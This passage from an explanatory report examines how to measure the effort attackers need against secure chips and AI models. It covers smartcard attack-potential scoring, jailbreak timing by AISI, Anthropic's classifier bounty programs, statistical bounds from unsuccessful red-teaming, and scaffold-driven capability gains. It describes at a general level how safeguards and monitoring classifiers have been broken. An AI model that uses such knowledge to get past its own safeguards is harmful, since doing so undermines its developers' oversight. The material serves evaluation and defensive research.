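The assumption that the first attacker shares everything is a worst case. ENISA notes that it may not hold for criminals working for profit, because they would have to share with their rivals.

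### Whose time counts

The points for time reflect how long an attacker would need, which may differ from how long the evaluator took. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, and evaluators rarely spend more than three months attacking one product. If the rating were based on the evaluators' time, no attack could be rated as taking longer than the laboratory was contracted to work.

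For the same reason, evaluators may extrapolate the time an attack would take, but only if they have found a way to attack the product and have measurements showing how the time scales up. Intuition or a lucky success is not enough. Suppose a laboratory recovers one byte of a 16-byte key in ten days and shows that the other bytes leak in the same way. The full key would take about 160 days, so the evaluators can award the points for more than four months without completing the attack. If the developer disputes a well-supported extrapolation, the laboratory has to run extra tests.

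The estimate also has to account for the evaluators' advantages. A laboratory that has tested similar chips for years has procedures and software that outsiders lack. ENISA therefore tells evaluators to rate the whole attack as if someone outside the laboratory were performing it.

### Are the points measurements?

The numbers rank categories, like finishing places in a race. Adding them also assumes that a point for time is worth the same as a point for expertise. The Common Criteria manual states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

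Adding points for expertise and time implies an exchange rate between skill levels, which neither table was meant to provide, and the results are odd. In the identification phase, an expert who needs under an hour scores 5 + 0 and a proficient person who needs just under a month scores 2 + 3, so the scheme treats the two as equal effort. In the general manual, an expert who needs a month (6 + 4) scores the same as a proficient person who needs two months (3 + 7), which implies that the expert works only twice as fast.

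The rating also depends on a panel's judgment. The laboratory argues for its figures, the developer can challenge them, and if they can't agree, the certification body decides. The 25 points in the first case above are the minimum for "moderate". If the developer's opponents on the panel persuaded the others that a proficient person could repeat the attack, the total would fall to 23, and the product would be rated as resisting only enhanced-basic attackers.

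The tables also go out of date as equipment becomes cheaper and easier to rent and new attacks appear. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), on which the EU document is based, certification bodies decide when a new type of attack has become "mature". After that, the time and expertise that went into developing it no longer earn points. The attack in the example could lose up to 8 of its 11 identification points, even though the chip had not changed.

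Defenders of the scheme can reply that its main purpose is consistency. The general manual's guidelines are meant to remove some of the subjectivity from evaluations. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, certification bodies are expected to harmonize their decisions within and between countries. A bank choosing between two chips can use the ratings if every laboratory would give the same attack roughly the same total, even if the points aren't units of any quantity.

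This is a good argument for using the points to compare products, but a weaker one for using them to judge whether a particular attacker could succeed, because laboratories can agree with one another and still be wrong about how much an expert can do in a month. Certification bodies can also test consistency by giving several laboratories descriptions of the same attacks, having them rate the attacks separately, and counting how often the totals land in different bands.

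A scheme is harder to apply consistently outside the setting it was built for. Jeremy O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, O'Donoghue (2026) complains that evaluators use the smartcard method in settings its designers never intended, because few other accepted methods exist. The method focuses on physical attacks, but the greater danger to a phone usually comes over the network.

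The scoring also handles chains of attacks poorly. O'Donoghue describes an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor that combined four separate vulnerabilities. Under the smartcard tables, an expert who spends just under a week on one vulnerability with standard equipment scores 8 points for identification (2 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment). If four such vulnerabilities take just under a month altogether, the work is four times as much, but the score rises only to 9 because time adds just one more point.

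### Rating work on a language model

An attack on a card usually has a clear finish, such as a recovered key, whereas someone working on a language model gets a score that can keep rising. To rate that work, evaluators would first have to fix a target score, such as 50% on a test of network intrusion, and then rate the least effort that reaches it. This is the reverse of measuring reachable capability, which starts from a budget and looks for the highest score.

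For a language model, expertise would need two entries, one for skill in modifying the model and one for skill in the domain, such as biology. Under the present rule, an attack that requires an expert engineer and a proficient biologist gets the same points as one that requires only the engineer. O'Donoghue suggests a similar division for software attacks, between general skill in analyzing software and earlier experience with the type of product.

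The time scale would need to account for the number of people. The existing scale measures calendar time, so one expert working for two months scores the same as ten experts in the same field working together for that long. Its last step also begins at four months, so a five-month project scores the same as a two-year one.

The price bands for equipment don't suit computing power, because attackers can rent a chip for a few dollars an hour instead of paying tens of thousands to buy it. The number of samples matters less for models than for cards, which some attacks destroy, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for free. Evaluators would do better to rate the type of access, from open weights to a chat window. The general manual's "window of opportunity" factor, which covers the risk of detection, could be useful for closed models, because their developers can shut down suspicious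 accounts.

The biggest change evaluators should make is to report what it takes to modify an open-weight model separately from what it takes to use the modified version. Once one team has modified the model, later users can download it. A single total would rise with that team's effort and make the model look safer, even though novices could use the modified version with no effort.

Some of the existing smartcard rules would carry over well to AI. Evaluators should count the private tools they have built over the years as work that an outsider would have to do, as smartcard laboratories do. The rules for special test samples, which are cards that developers sometimes lend to laboratories with some of the protections switched off, are also useful. The laboratory calculates the rating twice, once for an attacker who has no such card and once for the attack as it was actually done, with up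 to 9 points added to the second rating for how closely the developer guards the samples. Usually the lower total counts. AI developers similarly lend testers versions of a model that don't refuse dangerous requests, and calculating the rating both ways would show how much that access helped.

A scheme for language models would need revising more often than one for smartcards, because new methods and AI assistance change what a layman can do. O'Donoghue already lists AI agents as a new topic in estimating how long a software attack takes.

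### How much people in the same class differ

Even a carefully defined class contains people of different ability. The best-known estimate of the spread comes from an experiment by Sackman and colleagues, in which twelve experienced programmers, who averaged seven years in the field, each wrote and debugged two programs. The slowest took 170 hours to debug a program for solving algebraic equations, and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. If that ratio were typical, "100 hours of an experienced programmer's time" would be an almost meaningless measure.

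The ratio is misleading, though. The experiment compared working directly at a computer with handing in jobs and waiting two hours for the results, and the programmers could choose their programming language. Lampson (1967), in a critique published alongside the first report of the experiment, objected that the experimenters had not considered what their numbers meant. Dickey re-examined the original data in *Programmer Variability* (1981). The person who took 170 hours had written in machine language and waited for results, while the one who took 6 had used a higher-level language directly at the computer. After accounting for such differences, Dickey attributed a ratio of only about 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves.

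*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) made a similar correction. Comparing only people who had worked under the same conditions reduced the ratio to 14 to 1, and leaving out those who used machine language reduced it to 9.5 to 1. This last ratio is higher than Dickey's figure but only about a third of the original. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* still cited 28 to 1 in 2015.

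Any ratio of slowest to fastest also depends on how many people take part, because a larger group is likely to include someone slower and someone faster. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020) objects that the original conclusion relied on the extremes among twelve people instead of the whole distribution. Prechelt proposed dividing each group into a slower and a faster half and comparing the median person in each. Across 61 tasks and 614 people, the typical ratio was about 2 to 1, though it was often higher for writing programs. Many participants were students with similar training, so the differences among working programmers may be larger. But DeMarco and Lister found a ratio of 1.9 among 166 professionals from 35 organizations.

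Even if the slower half of a group takes only twice as long as the faster half, the slowest and fastest people can differ far more. Suppose that working times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow people, and that the slower half's median is twice the faster half's. In a typical group of 12 people, the slowest would then take about 5 times as long as the fastest. In a group of 1,000, the slowest would take about 28 times as long, which is the notorious ratio reported from a group of 12.

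This matters when a small red team stands in for many attackers. Under the same assumptions, if the median engineer takes 100 hours to modify a model, the fastest of five testers would typically take about 55 hours and the fastest of 1,000 attackers about 19, though all of them would be classed as competent engineers. The gap could well be wider for modifying models than for ordinary programming, since a person who never notices the crucial fault in a harness may not finish at all.

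## How are hours of work counted, and what can be concluded from them?

Two evaluators who both report "100 hours" may have counted different things. Active hours are the time people spend working on a task. Calendar time runs from start to finish, including nights and waiting. Person-hours add up the time of everyone on a team. Managers usually calculate them from staffing plans, so they tend to include idle time.

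Suppose two engineers start modifying a model at nine on Monday morning. Each spends three hours preparing data, and then they start a training run that lasts all night. One engineer spends an hour checking the result, starting at nine on Tuesday. Their employer has assigned both to the project for two eight-hour days.

| Measure | Hours in the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Active hours, summed over the team | 7 | Waiting for the training run |
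| Calendar time | 25 | The number of people |
| Assigned person-hours | 32 | How much of the assigned time people spent working |

Only active work counts as skilled hours, so this job adds seven to *h*. That is the right figure for comparing labor, but it leaves out the overnight wait, which matters to an attacker with a deadline. Calendar time doesn't show how many people worked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two weeks of concentrated work on improving a hacking agent, which would be about 80 hours for one person and 400 for five.

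All three measures also leave out work done before nine on Monday. If the engineers spent 200 hours the year before writing private software that prepares the data, evaluators should report those hours alongside the seven.

### Why ten people for a week are not one person for ten weeks

At 40 hours a week, ten people working for a week and one person working for ten weeks both put in 400 hours. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained in 1975 why the two aren't interchangeable. New people have to learn about the project, and the people who teach them get less done in the meantime. Team members also have to coordinate, and the number of pairs who might need to talk grows much faster than the team, reaching 45 for ten people. Some jobs can't be divided at all, because each step depends on the one before. Brooks concluded that adding people to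 a late software project makes it later, though he called this an "outrageous oversimplification".

In an invented example, a team of ten and a lone engineer each have 400 hours in total. If each person needs 10 hours to learn how the model and its software work, the team loses 100 hours and the engineer loses 10. If each team member also spends five hours in meetings, the team has 250 hours left and the engineer has 390.

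Training runs add a further limit. Suppose each run takes two working days and its result determines what to try next. The lone engineer can complete 25 runs in ten weeks and learn from each one. The team can run ten versions at once but has time for only two rounds, so it can change its approach only once.

Other work is easy to divide among people. For example, ten people who each try their own ideas for getting a forbidden answer out of a chatbot hardly need to coordinate, and one of them may notice in an hour what a lone engineer would miss in ten weeks. A modification budget should therefore give the number of people and the number of weeks as well as the total hours.

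### Ten minutes for one model, seven hours for another

Most published figures on attackers' hours cover only the work of getting around the safeguards on a closed model. These safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate filters that block them. An attacker who wants dangerous help from the model has to get past them first. Testers call a way of doing this a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on a whole range of forbidden requests.

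AISI timed its expert red-teamers as they looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two unnamed leading models, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The experts needed about 10 minutes for one model and over 7 hours for the other, roughly 40 times as long. AISI counted a jailbreak as found when the model complied with a high proportion of harmful requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

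The two times also measure different kinds of work. For the model that took 10 minutes, the experts found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the figure excludes the time spent discovering it. For the other model, which took 7 hours, they had to devise a new attack. In smartcard certification terms, the 10 minutes were mostly exploitation and the 7 hours mostly identification. If discovering the public weakness also took 7 hours, the two models would have been about equally hard for someone starting from nothing. The comparison is still useful to a defender, since an attacker in a hurry will look for public weaknesses first.

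Two models can't establish a trend, and AISI stresses that progress has been uneven. It had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, and basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent ones. The time needed for a jailbreak also depends on the kind of request. In a talk summarized in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of AISI gave figures of about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A figure in hours therefore applies only to the model and kind of request tested.

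The Decoder reported that in 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for malicious requests about cyberattacks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The six-hour result can't be added to the earlier comparison, which used biological requests, even though the time is close to the seven hours found there.

The research organization FAR.AI measures the effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four models, covering chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The tests used identical conditions, which makes the models easier to compare than AISI's two were. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while the testers did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But converting these dollars into hours of skilled work requires knowing how much of the cost is labor.

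All these figures depend on what counts as breaking a safeguard. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disputed a claim that someone had jailbroken the model, according to SecurityWeek. Someone who accepts the claim would record a short time to success, while someone who sides with Anthropic would record no success yet.

### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

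The largest published totals come from Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, AI models that monitor a chatbot's conversations and block dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month bounty program in which participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people and counted 183 as active. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but nobody found one. To qualify, a jailbreak had to produce answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

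Sharma and colleagues estimated participants' hours from usage logs. They divided the logs into blocks of equal length and counted a person as working during any block in which they sent a query. The estimate depends heavily on the length of the blocks. Someone who sent queries at 10:01 and 10:20 would be credited with 10 minutes using five-minute blocks, but 30 minutes using half-hour blocks. The researchers chose the length that best fitted the hours that 69 participants had reported in a survey. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is the low end of that range. Sharma and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the whole range too high.

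In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long challenge to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four participants got through all eight questions, each finishing on the sixth or seventh day. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline universal one.

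| Test | Protected model | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty program | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | 4,720 | None |
| Public challenge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with classifiers tested on chemical weapons | 3,700 | One, and one borderline |
| Later bounty test, reported in 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with redesigned classifiers that refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic | 1,736 | None |

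The table does not show that the prototype was stronger than the system in the public challenge. Challenge participants could check their answers with an automated grader as they worked, whereas those in the bounty program submitted a report and could usually revise it once. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have neither kind of help and would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, although in normal use it could have responded to the attacks. Challenge participants therefore probably achieved more in an hour than a real attacker would.

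Even if the conditions had been identical, the results would be too similar to rank the systems. The challenge accounted for 44% of the two tests' combined hours, so if both systems were equally hard to break, a single universal jailbreak would have been found in the challenge 44% of the time.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the 1,736-hour test along with tests of several other versions. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in one older version, and reported taking an average of 27 hours. In a version with a new type of classifier, testers found one universal jailbreak, after 100 hours.

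Getting past the safeguards doesn't necessarily give an attacker the model's full abilities. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks affected Claude Opus 4's performance on a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. A report of how many hours a jailbreak took should therefore include a score for the jailbroken model's abilities.

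### Counting the attempts that fail

The average of 27 hours covers only the four successes. Testers sent about 695,000 queries to that version in total. At the 1,736-hour test's pace of about 114 queries an hour, that would have taken around 6,100 hours, or roughly 1,500 hours for each universal jailbreak. This estimate is rough, since testers may have worked at a different pace or used more automation. Still, an evaluator who gave a typical tester 27 hours would almost certainly see no success.

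Leaving out failures always makes an attack look quicker than it is. Suppose six engineers try to get a model to reach a target score. Three succeed, after 20, 35 and 60 hours. Another quits after 40 hours, and the last two stop after 100 hours, when the money runs out. The successes took 38 hours on average, but that average excludes the 240 hours spent on the other three attempts. Statisticians call those attempts *right-censored*, meaning we know only that success would have taken longer than the time worked.

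Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they use a method called survival analysis. It counts each person for as long as they were trying:

- At 20 hours, one of the six engineers succeeds, so 5/6 have not yet succeeded.
- At 35 hours, one of the remaining five succeeds. The share without success falls to 5/6 × 4/5 = 2/3.
- At 40 hours, one engineer quits and leaves the count, but the share doesn't change.
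- At 60 hours, one of the remaining three succeeds. The share falls to 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

An estimated 5/9 of such engineers, or 56%, would succeed within 60 hours. This is the probability *p* of reaching the target score with a budget of 60 hours, so one such curve gives *p* for every budget up to 100 hours. Six people are far too few for a precise estimate, but the same method can be used with 600.

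*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses this approach to test AI agents, but counts strategies tried instead of hours. It includes the runs in which no strategy worked and measures the area under the curve of successes. This area distinguishes an agent that complies on the third strategy from one that complies only on the thirtieth.

### No success in 3,000 hours

When nobody succeeds, there is no curve to draw, but the hours still put a limit on how easy the attack can be. The simplest calculation assumes that every hour of work has the same small chance of success, whoever does it and however long they have been trying. If *λ* is the number of successes per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

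P(no success) = e^(−*λT*)

If testers have no success in 3,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on *λ* is the success rate at which they would have had a 5% chance of finding nothing. Setting e^(−3,000*λ*) equal to 0.05 gives *λ* = ln(20)/3,000, or about 0.001 successes an hour. Because ln(20) is very close to 3, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of hours, which statisticians call the rule of three.

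A determined attacker can work for a thousand hours, which is about half a working year. At the upper bound of one success per thousand hours, their chance of succeeding at least once in that time would be 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

| Hours worked by one attacker | Highest chance of success consistent with the test |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

These figures are upper limits, so the true chance could be zero. A test without a success can't distinguish a system that nobody can break from one that takes 2,000 hours to break. It is fairly good evidence that a casual attacker with 10 hours to spare would fail, but very little evidence that a professional with half a year would.

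Because the hours are uncertain, the bound is too. With Sharma and colleagues' mean estimate of 4,720 hours, the bound for a 1,000-hour attacker falls to 47%, and across their confidence interval it ranges from 33% to 60%. For the 1,736-hour test of the newer system, it is higher, at 82%, only because the test was shorter.

Bringing the limit down to 5% for a 1,000-hour attacker would take about 58,000 hours without a success, or 29 people working full time for a year. Few developers would pay for that before every release. The methodology behind FAR.AI's ranking, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), applies similar reasoning to money. When no tested attack was universal, it gives a lower limit on the cost of finding one instead of calling the model secure. If a universal jailbreak exists, FAR.AI is 95% confident that finding it would cost an attacker at least $14,200.

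### When some hours are worth more than others

Assuming a constant rate simplifies the calculation but ignores learning. In the bounty program, 3,000 hours divided among 183 people comes to a little over 16 hours each, so the test consisted almost entirely of early hours. Someone who works for months understands the system better and may be much more likely to succeed in hour 500 than in hour 5. If each person's rate rises in proportion to the hours they have already worked, 3,000 hours without a success would be consistent with a 46% chance of success for an attacker who works 100 hours, compared with 10% at a constant rate. For an attacker who works 1,000 hours, success could be nearly certain.

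Later hours may instead be less productive than earlier ones, because people usually try the most promising ideas first and are left with weaker ones if those fail. A long-term attacker would then do worse than the constant rate implies.

The public challenge weakly suggests that the rate was rising. Four people finished, all on the last two of the seven days. If success had been equally likely on each day, the chance of this would be under 1%. Learning could explain the timing, but so could the eight levels that participants had to get through and the cash prizes, which Anthropic announced only on the third day. If the prizes drew in so many people that half of the work took place on the last two days, the chance rises to about 6%.

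Hours of testing are less informative when testers try the same ideas. When 50 people read the same online guide and try the same published methods, most of them repeat a search that has already failed. If 3,000 hours of testing included only 1,000 hours' worth of different ideas, the upper bound on the rate would triple, and a 1,000-hour attacker with their own ideas could have up to a 95% chance of success instead of 63%. Repetition is also a problem when counting successes, and *AI Security Leaderboard* discounts near-duplicate attacks. But testers who share what they learn may achieve more per hour than a lone attacker, and the bound would then be too high for that attacker. Prizes for the first success, however, give testers a reason not to share.

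When testers differ in skill, a single success rate describes hardly any of them. Suppose experts did 300 of the 3,000 hours and the other testers had no real chance. Only those 300 hours are evidence about experts, whose rate could be as high as 0.01 successes an hour. An expert could then have up to a 63% chance of success after 100 hours, rather than after the 1,000 hours implied by the pooled rate. The pooled rate would also greatly overstate a novice's chance. Cunningham and colleagues report, for example, that participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak in one version of the classifiers, but experts working outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

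Differences in skill can also hide learning. If 10 experts each have a 10% chance of success per hour and 90 novices each have a 0.1% chance, the average rate at the start is about 1.1% an hour. After 30 hours, nearly all the experts have succeeded and left, and the average among those still trying is about 0.16%. The attack would seem to get harder with time, although no individual's chances have changed. If the novices were slowly improving, the departure of the experts could easily hide it.

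Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by publishing each tester's score on a separate skill test, active hours and whether they succeeded, instead of one total for everyone. Other researchers could then draw separate curves for experts and novices and check whether the success rate rises with experience. A developer that wants to know about attackers who spend 1,000 hours would also learn more by paying three experts for 1,000 hours each than by collecting 16 hours from each of 183 people.

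## How much more can a model do after skilled people have worked on it?

Getting past a model's refusals gives an attacker the abilities it already has, but further work can raise them. To find out what an extra skilled hour buys, an evaluator needs a curve of the model's score against the hours people have put in. This is reachable capability, *R*, with everything except the hours held fixed. Between *h*₁ and *h*₂ hours, the average gain per hour is

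(R(*h*₂) − R(*h*₁)) / (*h*₂ − *h*₁)

The gain per hour can change a great deal along the way, as in this invented example of one team improving a hacking agent.

| Hours so far | Score | Points per hour since the last row | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – | Ran the model in a standard harness |
| 10 | 40% | 2 | Repaired a tool that cut off long outputs |
| 50 | 46% | 0.15 | Reworded the instructions and added a file for notes |
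| 200 | 46% | 0 | Tried a dozen ideas that didn't help |
| 400 | 60% | 0.07 | Fine-tuned the model on its own successes |

The team made its early gains by fixing a simple fault. The score then stayed at 46% until some time after hour 200, when a new technique raised it all at once. The 0.07 points per hour in the last row is therefore only an average. Evaluators who stopped at hour 200 would have reported 46%, leaving an elicitation gap of 14 points.

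The capability people can reach can't fall with more hours of work, because they can always go back to an earlier version. Measured capability can still fall, because teams choose between versions by their scores on practice tasks, and the latest version may fit those tasks too closely to do well on new ones.

### Simple faults, found early or late

Some of the largest published gains come from people who re-tested a model or a benchmark after a poor first result. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives two examples from hacking. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 originally reported a 5% success rate on one class of memory attacks, and Google's Project Zero raised it to 100% with straightforward changes to the agent. On another set of exercises, the reported success rate with GPT-4o was at most 40%, and researchers including Petrov and Volkov reached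 92% with the same model after five weeks of work. At 40 hours a week, that is 200 hours for one person, or 800 for the four people who signed the paper on that result.

A very small change to a prompt can raise a model's scores on some kinds of task. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares two nearly identical prompts for one coding agent. The altered prompt raised the average score in all four setups of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games and in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, though it used more tokens. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the effects were small and mixed. An hour spent on that prompt would look far more productive in a test on puzzles than in one on command-line tasks, so each kind of task needs its own curve.

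How soon a team gains from fixing a simple fault depends on who is looking for it. OpenAI's staff read through the model's attempts at the puzzle games, then nearly tripled a score by turning on two settings. A team that never read the attempts might have worked for months with little improvement before seeing the same jump, and would probably have credited it to some new technique.

### Why one team's plateau is not a ceiling

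A team's score can stop rising because the model has reached its limit or because the team has run out of ideas, and the curve looks the same either way. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading open-source scaffolds, all running GPT-4o on the same 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147, but 184 were solved by at least one of the five, and only 52 by all of them. If the best scaffold's developers had taken 147 as the model's limit, they would have missed 37 problems that GPT-4o solved with the other scaffolds.

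Some of those 37 may reflect luck, since five attempts with a single scaffold would probably also solve more problems than one attempt. Running the best scaffold five times and counting the different problems it solved would show how much the other designs added. Whether the gain comes from luck or design may not matter to an attacker if the target allows repeated attempts and success is easy to recognize, because they can run all five scaffolds and keep whatever works.

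A plateau is more convincing when separate teams reach it by different routes. METR tracks models by their time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR usually runs models in its own simple scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared these with the AI companies' coding products, which skeptics suspected would do much better, and found no statistically significant difference for either of the two models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in METR's simplest scaffold in 50.7% of resamplings of the data, and GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's scaffold in 14.5%.

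The companies have presumably put far more hours into their products than METR put into a simple loop, so this is fairly good evidence that more work on general-purpose scaffolds would have gained little on those tasks. It is weaker evidence about attackers, because Claude Code and Codex are mostly used with a person checking in. In the tests, GPT-5 sometimes offered further help even though there was no user. METR also thought that minor changes, such as prompts telling the agents not to give up early, could bring moderate gains. The comparison covered only scaffolds, so it doesn't show what fine-tuning might add.

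Under METR's guidelines (2024), evaluators should declare that they don't expect another team to improve their score significantly, and ideally another team would then try. If that team succeeds, the elicitation gap is at least as large as the improvement, since a third team might do better still. If it fails, the result applies only to people with roughly that team's skill and hours.

### Two weeks' work at the AI Security Institute

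In 2025 AISI tested how far it could raise a leading model's score on its hacking tasks. It already had a scaffold that it considered its best, and it spent two weeks trying to improve on it using a separate set of tasks. It improved the agent's command-line tool, added information about attack patterns to the agent's instructions, and reorganized the agent for longer jobs. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also needed about 13% as many tokens as a non-optimized one to reach a 25% success rate.

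AISI ran each agent at least ten times with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so the gain is unlikely to come from one lucky run. But the result covers only two levels of effort, and the first is not zero hours, because people had already worked on the older scaffold. AISI also doesn't give the size of the team. One person working full time would have gained a point for about every 8 hours of work, whereas a team of five would have needed about 40 hours of combined work per point. If the gains continued at the same pace, an attacker with 100 hours could add about 12 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

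AISI doesn't do this much work on every model. It acknowledges that it often can't fine-tune the models it tests and doesn't always build scaffolds for them. It also limits performance on purpose when it estimates time horizons on hacking tasks, using a simple scaffold and a low token limit because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a horizon. The scores are comparable between models, but AISI warns that they understate what the models can do. Anyone using them to judge what an attacker could do would have to add the missing gain, and there is no curve showing how large it is.

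The AI Security Institute wrote a checklist to make its experiments more consistent. Researchers should set a baseline, run a pilot study, and keep test material out of the tuning material. They should also find and fix egregious failures, give the model suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of the work as norms that will keep changing.

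Researchers also report negative results, partly so that colleagues don't repeat the same work. The curve should include the hours spent on these failed ideas too. The institute's published summary of the checklist doesn't mention recording hours or the researchers' skill. Adding both would take little extra work, since the researchers already share their results in a standard format.

### Palisade's hacking competitions

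Petrov and Volkov's employer, Palisade Research, tried opening the work to outsiders. In March 2025 it held a 48-hour contest with the hacking-exercise company Hack The Box, in which AI agents and human teams attempted the same 20 challenges in code-breaking and software analysis. Palisade offered $7,500 in prizes to the teams that built the agents. It had chosen the challenges so that one of its own earlier agents would solve about half of them.

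Palisade's purpose-built agent solved 14 of the 20 challenges, but four of the seven agents in the contest solved 19. Three of those four came from outside teams. The fourth was also Palisade's, an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code with instructions for hacking contests. So Palisade could have found this five-challenge gap in-house by trying a different product.

Two teams reported how long they had worked, and both solved 19 challenges. CAI had spent about 500 hours developing its own scaffold, and a participant called Imperturbable had spent 17 hours on agent design. The contest can't show how much the extra hours helped, because only one challenge was left unsolved and even a far better agent could have gained only one more point. The teams could also use different models, and Petrov and Volkov didn't test the developers' skill. Imperturbable started from two existing agents, Claude Code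 and EnIGMA, which drew on many hours of other people's work. Most of Imperturbable's prompt changes were meant to stop the model from guessing answers, make it inspect each task before choosing a strategy, and recommend tools it could use more easily.

The extra hours may have helped in a harder contest a week later, where CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and Palisade's version of Claude Code, which had matched CAI in the first contest, solved 5. About two-thirds of the challenges required connecting to outside machines, which Palisade's software was not designed to do. Imperturbable didn't enter, so there is no second score to compare with the 17 hours.

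Petrov and Volkov conclude that prizes are a cheap way to find overlooked capabilities. Even if CAI had won the whole $7,500, Palisade would have paid only $15 for each hour of development. But CAI had its own reasons to build the agent, and the contest mostly gave Palisade access to work CAI had already done. A sponsor who wanted 500 new hours would have to pay more. The prize also failed to attract some of the people Palisade most wanted. Palisade invited nine startups that build hacking agents, and none accepted, though CAI came forward without an invitation. Criminals with good agents have even less reason to show them in public.

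### METR's measurement in 2024

In an earlier experiment, METR (2024) measured the effect of the developer's work separately from that of the evaluators' work. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, server repair and questions that required research. The base model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions, succeeded on about 5% of the tasks with a basic scaffold. OpenAI's later training of the same model raised this to about 30%, roughly as large a gain as METR found when it replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

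METR then tried to improve the agent. It added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to about 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that dramatic gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

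It's unclear whether OpenAI or METR gained more per hour of work, because OpenAI's hours are unknown and METR described its own work only as "nontrivial effort". If each rating took one minute, the ratings alone took about 150 hours. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and thought more work would have raised that model's score, so the developer's share of the gain is probably overstated.

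An attacker's starting point depends on which version of the model they can access. Someone using the released GPT-4 already benefited from OpenAI's training and could hope for something like METR's 8-point gain. Someone who had stolen only the base model would have had to reproduce that training or find a substitute. Attackers can also choose a scaffold that makes the model perform worse. METR ran two public agents, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, on the same model, and both did noticeably worse than its own basic scaffold.

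### Do better models leave less to gain?

Coding tests suggest that newer models may gain less from a better scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. For the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The range is smaller partly because high scores leave less room for improvement, but the best scaffold also removed a smaller share of the worst scaffold's failures, about 16% compared with 30% for the older model. The survey also finds that a scaffold's complexity doesn't predict how well it works, so hours spent adding features may not improve results.

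AISI found a similar pattern on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. In late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal one, but the difference later shrank. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds were becoming less important, the benchmark was running out of difficult problems, or scaffold developers had not yet caught up with the latest models.

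Outside coding, the evidence points the other way. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the gap between scaffolds was largest for Claude Opus 4.7, at 28 percentage points, and only 6 points for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for more capable models. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures halves it. The weakest scaffold on those questions also had different web tools from the others, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, evaluators can't assume that a strong new model needs less work than the last one. The companies may have trained their models so heavily on coding that outsiders can add little there, but an attacker's task may be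 much less like coding.

### The missing hours

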